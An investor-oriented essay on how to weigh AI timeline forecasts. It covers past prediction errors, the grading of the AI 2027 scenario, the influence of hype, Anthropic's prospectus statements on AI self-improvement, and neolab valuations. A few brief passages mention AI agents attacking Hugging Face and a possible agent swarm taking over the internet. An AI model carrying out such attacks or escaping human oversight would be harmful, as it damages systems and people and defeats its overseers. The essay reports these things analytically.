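Sceptics have missed too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that good chess programs were still a long way off, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right about why the programs of the time would fail. But Dreyfus also wrote that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that nobody could yet do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He didn't foresee that researchers would develop methods to overcome the weaknesses he had found, and digital computers went on to beat every human at chess.

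Brooks made a similar mistake more recently when he predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting that the era of deep learning was over. OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, that year.

A detailed model can also go wrong because of a single input. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train human-level AI. In a later review of her model, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander wrote that she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what the same computing power could do, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, and 200% to a 243-fold gain.

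Short-range forecasts are easier to check. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

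The gap is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-5.2 earned its score on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark's problems change over time, so later sets could be harder. The third-quarter set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment below the post. The experts' forecast of 14% would have meant about two, so they missed by roughly three problems. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

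Another group predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
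| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right about two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their worst error for an investor was on revenue, which was almost twice the forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

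These forecasters expected rapid progress in AI, with a median date of 2030 for machines that beat people at every task. Even so, their revenue forecast was too low, and an investor who cut it on the assumption that enthusiasts always expect too much would have made it less accurate.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It depicts AI taking over coding and then developing into superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. The scenario included many numbers, so the group could later measure how far real progress had fallen behind it.

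According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that rate, a year of real progress equals about eight months of progress in the scenario.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the originally published graph, which contained an error, or a corrected one. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that coding uplift scored very low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

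The group averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75% instead.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, with about 75% as their working figure. The rise from 65% isn't proof that AI had sped up, because they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They judged the scenario less accurate about mid-2026 than about the start of the year. For instance, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in the scenario, but it did not appear to have done so in reality.

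People who grade their own forecasts can be generous. Kurzweil's 1999 book made predictions for 2009, and assessments he commissioned found 102 out of 108 correct. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge his predictions, only 42% of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", even though they allowed him two extra years. The AI Futures Project gave itself much lower marks than Kurzweil gave himself and published a spreadsheet of its predictions and results, so a sceptic can redo the grading.

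### Stretching the wait

An investor can turn that pace into a correction by dividing the predicted wait by it:

corrected wait = predicted wait ÷ pace

A forecast that a system will arrive in three years, once corrected, becomes 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4.0 years at the later pace or 3 ÷ 0.65 = 4.6 years at the earlier one. At the 31% yearly return that venture firms reported wanting, $100 is worth about $44 today if it arrives in three years and about $29 if it arrives in 4.6 years.

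Lifland and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their own scenario. If coding automation was due at the start of 2027, it was 21 months away when the scenario came out. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months, until August 2027, which agrees with their estimate of mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

The correction has an advantage over one based on famous failures, because the graders counted successes as well as misses. People remember Simon's chess prediction partly because it was so wrong. Chess took four times as long as he expected, and correcting a three-year forecast by the same factor would stretch it to 12 years. Keenable's list includes only missed predictions, one for each of 29 people, so it can't show how often those people were right. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical researchers in the early years may have had less reason to publish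 forecasts. Any list of failures also contains too many short forecasts, because long ones take longer to fail. A prediction made in 2020 for 2060, for example, can't miss its deadline for decades.

Some missed deadlines are near misses. Keenable includes a 2025 prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code. The prediction missed its deadline, but an investor would lose far less from a delay of about a year than from a capability that never arrived.

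The 65% to 75% range still comes from one scenario, graded over little more than a year, and the pace can change. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the year their original scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those events would continue until the end of 2028.

An investor should also avoid correcting a forecast twice. The AI Futures Project had already lengthened its timelines during 2025, partly because progress was slower than in its scenario. Dividing its newer forecasts by 0.75 would correct again for an error it had already taken into account. Stretching a timeline this way makes more sense for an old forecast that nobody has updated, or for a company that keeps announcing dates without checking its earlier ones.

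### Starting from 70 years without success

A second correction replaces forecasters' predictions with an estimate based on how long people have been trying. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for an event that has never happened. It starts by assuming that every yearly chance of success from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

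The Dartmouth project took place in 1956, 70 years before 2026. If AGI has not yet arrived, the rule gives it a 1/72 chance (1.4%) of arriving in the next year and a 10/81 chance (12%) of arriving in the next ten. The ten-year chance is a little less than ten times the one-year chance because each year without success makes success in the following year slightly less likely.

The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Someone might argue that the serious attempt started with the success of deep learning in 2012, or with ChatGPT in 2022.

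| Count starts in | Years without success | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2012 | 14 | 6% | 40% |
| 2022 | 4 | 17% | 67% |

The later starting points look more relevant to today's methods, but an investor who chooses one because AI has recently improved is no longer using the simple rule alone. With only four years of failure, the result also comes mostly from the assumption that every possible yearly probability of success was equally likely.

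Counting calendar years gives 1960 the same weight as 2026, although researchers now have far more computing power. Forecasters can instead count each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the largest model as a separate attempt. Suppose there have been 20 such increases since the 1950s and there will be five more in the next ten years (illustrative figures). The chance of success in those ten years is then 5/26, or 19%, compared with 12% when counting calendar years. If growth in computing power slowed and there were only two more increases, the chance would be 2/23, or 9%.

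Neither count reflects what AI can do now, so the rule would still give 12% if the best program could only play draughts. An investor can start from 12% and adjust it for current evidence. Suppose the investor thinks coding agents as good as today's are three times as likely to exist if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. The starting odds of 10 to 71 become 30 to 71, and the probability rises to 30%. The factor of three is only a guess, but a sceptic who thinks coding agents reveal little about AGI can use a number closer to one and see how much the answer changes.

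The unadjusted rule gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036. The median expert's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a similar figure, roughly 15%, if the probability rises steadily until 2039. By 2050 the gap is wider, with 25% from the rule and 40% from the panel. The experts know about AI's past failures and may already have lowered their forecasts because of them, so an investor who lowers the panel's numbers further needs a reason that the panel is unlikely to have considered.

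## Judging how far hype has moved a forecast

Investors hear about future AI largely from people who want their money, and forecasters read the same news as everyone else. Hype, meaning public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence offered for them, can therefore move a forecast. An investor who relies on such a forecast pays for the hype without noticing. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because people who make bold claims sometimes have good evidence that they haven't published.

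### How claims can change a forecast

People tend to believe what they keep hearing. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the other statements stayed about the same. The students were judging factual claims rather than forecasts, and there seems to be no similar experiment on AI timelines.

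A frequently quoted date can also become an anchor, a starting number that people don't adjust far enough from. In the classic experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. "AGI by 2027" may work the same way. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, but the title kept the earlier year in circulation. The closest experimental evidence about AI comes from AI Impacts, whose respondents gave earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for the probability by a given year. This shows that the form of a question affects forecasts, but it doesn't test the effect of quoting a date.

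Most people can't check what an AI company's staff know, so they have to decide whom to trust. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss tested how trust in a source affects readers' opinions. Students read articles on topics such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across all the topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they didn't. A month later the difference had largely gone, apparently because readers remembered the claim better than its source.

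Deference can involve several steps. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported METR's estimate of how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI. Its audience had to trust METR, which had to rely on data from Anthropic.

Forecasters also copy each other. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered each factual question five times. Students who saw the others' answers between rounds gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Copying can still make sense for one person, because a group's median is usually more accurate than a single guess. But an investor learns much less from five forecasts of 2030 if four of the forecasters had already seen the first.

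Finally, a forecast can seem to move when only the definition has changed, as when Grady and Huang declared that AGI had already arrived. Headlines can have the same effect. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet a threshold for how fast its models improve. That threshold could be met while people were still directing the research, but UA.News ran the headline *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Playtech's Romanian article *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) refers in its headline to AI "capable of improving itself", although its text explains that there is no evidence of such a system. Of the evidence about AI itself, the evidence on definitions is also the strongest, since AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations produced median dates 69 years apart.

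### Promises that help to make themselves true

Hype can also change the future it describes. Sociologists call the study of this effect the "sociology of expectations", which Borup, Brown and colleagues reviewed in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). A developer promises a capability, and investors fund it because they believe the promise. Researchers join the field, suppliers expand, and rivals start similar projects for fear of falling behind. Eventually the promise becomes a target that people feel obliged to meet.

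Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because chip makers believed it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later revised the rate to every two years. Chip makers built that pace into their shared plans and spent heavily to keep up with it.

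Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees from its share offering and a private sale to business partners, according to Observer, and the money would help pay for better models. By buying shares, people who believed in those models made them somewhat more likely. But money can't make up for a missing idea, as Japan found with the Fifth Generation project. An investor should ask whether the promised system needs mostly chips and staff or a discovery that nobody has made. The sociologists rely mainly on case studies, which don't measure how much a promise speeds up development.

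Confidence also varies with a person's distance from the work. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), described a "certainty trough". The engineers who built the systems knew their weaknesses and had doubts, and outsiders who opposed the systems had doubts too. The managers and officials in between, who were committed to the programme but didn't do the technical work, were the most certain. An investor who has spoken only to a company's executives may have heard from the most certain people there.

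### The hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle, which the firm has published since 1995, is a curve of expectations over time. Expectations rise after a technology first attracts attention, reach a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner places each technology on the curve every year. The curve appeals to investors because it seems to show when to sell and when to buy back.

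Most technologies do not follow the hype cycle. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the hype cycle charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared for only one year, and just a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the stages roughly as the curve predicts. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Investing in a technology only because people have become disappointed in it would therefore usually be a mistake.

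Steinert and Leifer criticised the hype cycle's weak theoretical basis in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010) and found inconsistencies in how technologies moved along the curve from one year to the next. The curve also doesn't measure sales. Gartner placed generative AI in the trough in 2025, but Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose that year from $1.4 billion in March, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), to $9 billion in December. Many companies may have been disappointed with their own projects, but an investor who sold for that reason would have missed the growth.

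### Does hype make the public expect AI too soon?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. This suggests that hype doesn't mainly mislead people who know little about AI, because if it did, the public should expect AI sooner than the experts do.

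The public's date is probably too late, since METR's trend points to early 2027 even at its slower pace. But the gap between the groups doesn't measure the effect of hype, because the public might have answered 2045 without the bold claims. To measure that effect, someone would have to show such claims to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' answers.

Other surveys are less consistent, partly because their questions cover different things. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The public was more worried than the experts, but that doesn't mean it expected the technology sooner.

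Two surveys about conscious AI show how much the public's answer can depend on the question. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues asked American adults in 2023 when sentient AI would arrive, and the median answer was in five years. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely AI with subjective experience was to exist by certain years. The median estimate for 2034 was 30% among the public and 25% among researchers, rising to 60% and 70% for 2100. The public's median date in the first survey was therefore around 2028, but the median member of the public in the second thought such AI unlikely even by 2034.

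The popular claim may hold for vague ideas that people know from films, but the evidence doesn't support it for a measurable skill such as finishing a day's work.

### The walk-back of 2025

In 2025, forecasts of AGI shifted to later dates, and Cahn explains this partly by what well-known people said. Silicon Valley's leaders had often mentioned 2027, he wrote, but had been gradually backing away from that date since June. He saw the turning point as three interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, with Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Cahn expected the later dates to spread beyond Silicon Valley in 2026.

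Patel published the first of the three interviews in late September, so the interviews can't have started a retreat that began in June. Forecasters had also seen new evidence by then. In July METR published an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, and many users found GPT-5, released in August, less impressive than they had hoped. The interviews may have changed minds or only made it respectable to say what people already thought.

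Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast was about 2031 at the start of 2025 and around 2033 in the second half of the year. By 26 July 2026 it had moved earlier, to October 2032. Forecasters had reversed only a little of the delay, even though coding agents had improved a great deal.

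One reason may be the question's definition, which requires the system to pass tests of knowledge, programming and conversation and also to assemble a model car. Better coding agents help little with assembling the car. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, and its median on the same July day was August 2028, four years earlier than the harder question's. A median can also move when nobody has changed their mind, because new users join and Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts.

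To judge whether hype has moved a forecast, the reasons forecasters give are more useful than the date of the change. Companies tend to make their boldest claims when they release new models, so a forecast that moves that week could be responding to the claims, the model or other forecasters. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for faster progress, and Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates that same day. They credited METR's investigation, which had appeared five days before, rather than the filing.

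### What speakers stand to gain

A simple calculation shows roughly how far a claim should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and raises this to 30% after a chief executive announces that AGI is close. The odds have risen from 20:80 to 30:70, a factor of about 1.7. The change is justified only if the executive was about 1.7 times as likely to make the announcement if AGI is close as if it isn't.

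An executive who is raising money might say that AGI is close whether or not it is, perhaps with a 90% chance if it is close and an 80% chance if it isn't. The claim is then only 1.125 times as likely if AGI is close, so a forecast of 20% should rise to about 22%. If the forecaster moved to 30% instead, the other eight points came from hype. A claim that hurts the speaker deserves more weight. Suppose the same executive would admit that a central project has failed with a 5% chance if AGI is close and a 20% chance if it isn't. That admission should lower the forecast from 20% to about 6%. These percentages are guesses, but a forecaster has to believe something like them to justify changes of this size.

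Developers gain from bold claims. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic warned of self-improving AI in June as it was preparing to list its shares. In the post containing that warning, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Even a warning that a product might endanger humanity can work as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential are, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. But warnings also hurt developers' business by inviting regulation and frightening some customers.

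Executives can also sincerely believe forecasts that benefit them. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that he was "one of the most bullish" about how fast AI would improve, and that he wanted to say so more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. People who think AI will advance quickly are more likely to found AI companies, so investors would hear many optimistic forecasts from founders even if no founder exaggerated.

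Insiders may also have evidence that outsiders lack. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled depended on models the public had never seen. A sceptic looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the internal evidence.

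Better information doesn't cancel out a financial interest, however. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared recommendations by stock analysts at banks that had just sold a company's shares with those by analysts at other firms. The banks had examined the companies closely, but the shares their analysts recommended did worse.

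Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising the kind of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and would be embarrassed if that AI reached human level soon. Yann LeCun, who argues that large language models won't reach it, left Meta to start a company that uses a different method. Sutskever also runs a rival AI company, so he had a stake in what he said in the interview Cahn cites. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong, but they are a reason to examine their evidence as carefully as a developer's.

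### An essay and a prospectus

Anthropic's statements are an unusually good test of whether claims change with the audience. Its chief executive wrote for the public about self-improving AI in September 2026, and the company covered the same subject in its prospectus six weeks later. Under American law, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its prospectus, even unintentional ones.

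Liability makes a company more cautious in its claims, but it also tends to make lawyers include every risk they can think of, because a specific warning helps the company defend itself if things go wrong. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that risks took up about 80 of the 261 main pages in Anthropic's draft, or 31%, compared with 14% in SpaceX's prospectus. Companies also have more freedom when they state opinions. For example, an investor would find it hard to sue over Anthropic's prediction that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, because the company introduced it with "we believe" (KJZZ, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026).

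Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He gave no number, but Anthropic's safety policy is more exact. One way to meet its threshold is for one year to bring as much progress as two normally would, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared Anthropic's documents on the subject.

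| 2026 | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two |
| September | Amodei's essay | AI was advancing "drastically faster" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one in the past and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
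| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall pace |

Amodei's wording in the essay was closer to the private evidence than the public risk report was, but "drastically" is too vague to check. The essay looks like hype aimed at the public because it sounds bolder than the risk report before it and the first prospectus after it. However, METR had read the unredacted risk report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

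A change of audience cannot explain the differences between the three versions of the prospectus either, because Anthropic wrote all of them for investors. New evidence and legal caution are both possible explanations. METR published its findings on 5 November, between the two amendments. American courts have also ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, which may be why Anthropic added that it had missed an acceleration before.

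Claiming to have met the threshold could have helped sell shares a week before they began trading. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and a company trying to create excitement would probably have made one. The claim also comes with expensive plans, including closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. Outsiders still can't fully check the claim, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

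Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus on 2 November that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News. This limits any claim about self-improvement, including Anthropic's own, even though its business plan centres on using AI to build better AI.

The essay and the prospectus differ more on danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that people within the company share this concern, but the passages Nolan quotes include no probability. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and plays down the danger to look like a normal company. David Hsu of the Wharton School reads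 the same document as a stark admission. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that even early in his career he thought it fundamentally wrong to imagine AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. This view is reasonable, but it makes his 10% to 25% estimate hard to use or test.

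The September essay and the draft prospectus also differ in tone on speed. In the essay, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. In the prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the essay, so an investor who expected the essay to delay the company's next product would have been wrong. The two documents don't quite contradict each other, because Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting progress, and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone concerned outside evaluators.

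### Checking a single claim

In his September essay, Amodei also worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Six checks help an investor decide how much such a claim should move a forecast:

- **When does it fall due?** Amodei's period runs from March to September 2027. Anyone repeating "six to twelve months" in December 2026 has quietly moved it three months later.
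- **What would count?** He wrote of a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possible damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. But he worried only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so a quiet 2027 would not prove him wrong.
- **What evidence comes with it?** He cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That was a real event, but it did little economic damage, and the step from there to the whole internet rests on his judgement of how fast AI is improving.
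- **How have the speaker's earlier claims turned out?** His prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code came true at Anthropic about a year late.
- **What does the speaker gain?** Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer and was about to sell shares. Amodei also called for limits that would bind his own company, which weakens the suspicion that he was only selling.
- **Does the claim change with the audience?** Boston 25 News compares the warning with the prospectus, in which Anthropic wrote that AI could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention". That wording keeps the danger but drops the date, so an investor should put less weight on the six to twelve months than on the risk itself.

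## Pricing a system that has not been built

Some AI companies ask investors for money before they have a product or revenue. Many of them are neolabs, start-ups that raise money at this stage to do AI research. Investors can't value these companies by their sales, and a forecast of when a capability will arrive doesn't give a price.

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known neolab. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024. In November 2025 he said on a podcast that he had some promising ideas he wanted to investigate, but he didn't promise a breakthrough, a product or revenue. By January 2026 investors had put $3 billion into the company, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion, according to Mint.

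### Why investors pay for research

A venture fund can lose its money on most companies and still do well. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of 20 neolabs, and each lab either returns 33 times the investment after eight years or becomes worthless. One success would turn the fund's $1 billion into $1.65 billion, a return of about 6.5% a year. Two would turn it into $3.3 billion, or 16% a year.

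OpenAI and Anthropic began as research labs. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that invests in neolabs, calls them "existence proofs". They show that a research lab can become enormously valuable, but an investor can't work out from two successes how often that happens.

Spreading money over 20 labs also helps less if they all depend on the same idea. Many neolabs are betting that today's methods will stop working. In *Better Wings*, the venture firm GV explains its investment in the neolab Flapping Airplanes by arguing that "the next leap won't come from a bigger cluster" of chips but from a different approach. If bigger clusters do keep producing better models, many of the 20 investments could fail together.

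Investors may also recover something from a failed lab because its researchers are scarce. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* describes a first round of $100 million or $200 million as a way to lock in five to ten top researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta offers them huge pay packages. A larger company that wants the team may later buy the whole lab. But researchers can leave one at a time, in which case investors receive nothing. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati co-founded, lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two to OpenAI in January 2026.

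Finally, investors worry that the price will soon be too high for them. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in January 2026, when it had 11 employees. In October it raised $1 billion at a reported $6 billion valuation, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*. The valuation quadrupled, but if both figures include the new cash, the January investors' shares rose by a factor of only 3.3, because the company's existing shares were worth $5 billion just before the October investment.

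David Cahn, who expects AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, led Sequoia Capital's January investment in Flapping Airplanes. He told the Wall Street Journal that he was interested in the 22-year-old who would spend the next ten years trying to find AGI. The investment fits his timeline, and Sequoia can wait because its fund is open-ended.

Nvidia, which also backed Flapping Airplanes, has a different reason to invest. The lab wants to train models with less data and make better use of each chip, and Ámbito's *Neolabs* suggests that Nvidia wants to encourage work that gets more out of its processors. Nvidia could therefore benefit from the research even if its shares in the lab lost money, so the price it paid may mislead other investors who treat it as a purely financial judgement.

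### How much money neolabs have raised

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had released a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that raised $40 billion, but its figures cover three years and may use a broader definition.

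A few companies account for much of the money. Singh reports that Nvidia put another $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, bringing the lab's total to $8 billion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni lists the most valuable young labs in a column for the technology news site GeekWire. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, comes first, with $16.2 billion raised, a $38 billion valuation and no product.

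In December 2026 Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first round, according to Inc. Russia. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had founded the lab in August with three others from Google, and it had 43 employees. The lab is building AI agents that propose experiments, run them and use the results to plan the next ones. Dean says the agents have completed more than 5,000 automated cycles of improving the lab's models and infrastructure, but that number doesn't measure how much they improved. The company has not disclosed a valuation, a business model or a date for its first product, so outsiders can't assess the price investors paid.

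### The sceptics

Ali Ghodsi, who runs the software company Databricks, thinks investors have stopped caring whether AI start-ups sell anything. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies* that Ghodsi called companies with billions in funding and zero revenue "clearly a bubble". Databricks competes with such start-ups for staff and investors' money, but many investors share his doubts.

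Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital told the Wall Street Journal that the vast majority of neolabs would end up with something only slightly better than what already exists, and that being slightly better doesn't matter. This affects what a neolab is worth, because customers may not leave OpenAI or Anthropic for a model that is 10% better, and the larger companies may match the improvement within months. Asher Spector of Flapping Airplanes disagrees, and according to Ámbito, he thinks getting even 10% more out of every chip could be worth a lot because he expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data. Both could be right if the lab licensed its method to the big developers instead of competing with them.

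The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged*, from June 2025, argued that valuations were out of control unless superintelligence was close. The break-even calculation below shows how strongly a justifiable valuation depends on when superintelligence arrives.

The best evidence on how such companies fare comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026), which followed up on 14 start-ups, most of them model developers, that had led the field two years earlier. Nine had stalled. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost most of their key people or sold themselves mainly for their staff. S&P measured success by growth in valuation, which it calls a crude benchmark, and warns that a stalled company hasn't necessarily failed.

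Investing in all 14 labs may not have been a mistake, even with a high failure rate. An investor who put the same amount into each would recover the whole sum if just one rose 14-fold. The 14 included Anthropic, whose fully diluted valuation rose about 30-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, though part of that increase belonged to newly issued shares. S&P's finding is much worse for an investor who picks one or two labs, or who buys after the eventual winner has become expensive.

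### The break-even probability

An investor can calculate how likely success must be to justify a price. Suppose someone pays $60 million for 1% of a lab, which values the lab at $6 billion, and wants a 15% annual return. After eight years, the stake must be worth $60 million × 1.15⁸, or about $184 million, averaged across the possible outcomes.

The lab will probably sell more shares during those eight years, which could reduce the investor's stake from 1% to 0.4%. That stake would be worth $2 billion if the lab succeeds and is then worth $500 billion. This example assumes the stake would be worth nothing if the lab fails. The investor breaks even when the stake's expected value is $184 million, which requires about a 9% chance of success.

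The size of the stake cancels out, so the same calculation works for the whole company:

break-even probability = price × (1 + required return)^years ÷ (value if successful × share kept after dilution)

The next table uses the same $6 billion price, $500 billion value on success and 40% share. The middle column shows the present value, discounted at 15% a year, of the $200 billion that would belong to today's owners (40% of $500 billion).

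| Years until success | Present value of $200bn | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $114bn | 5% |
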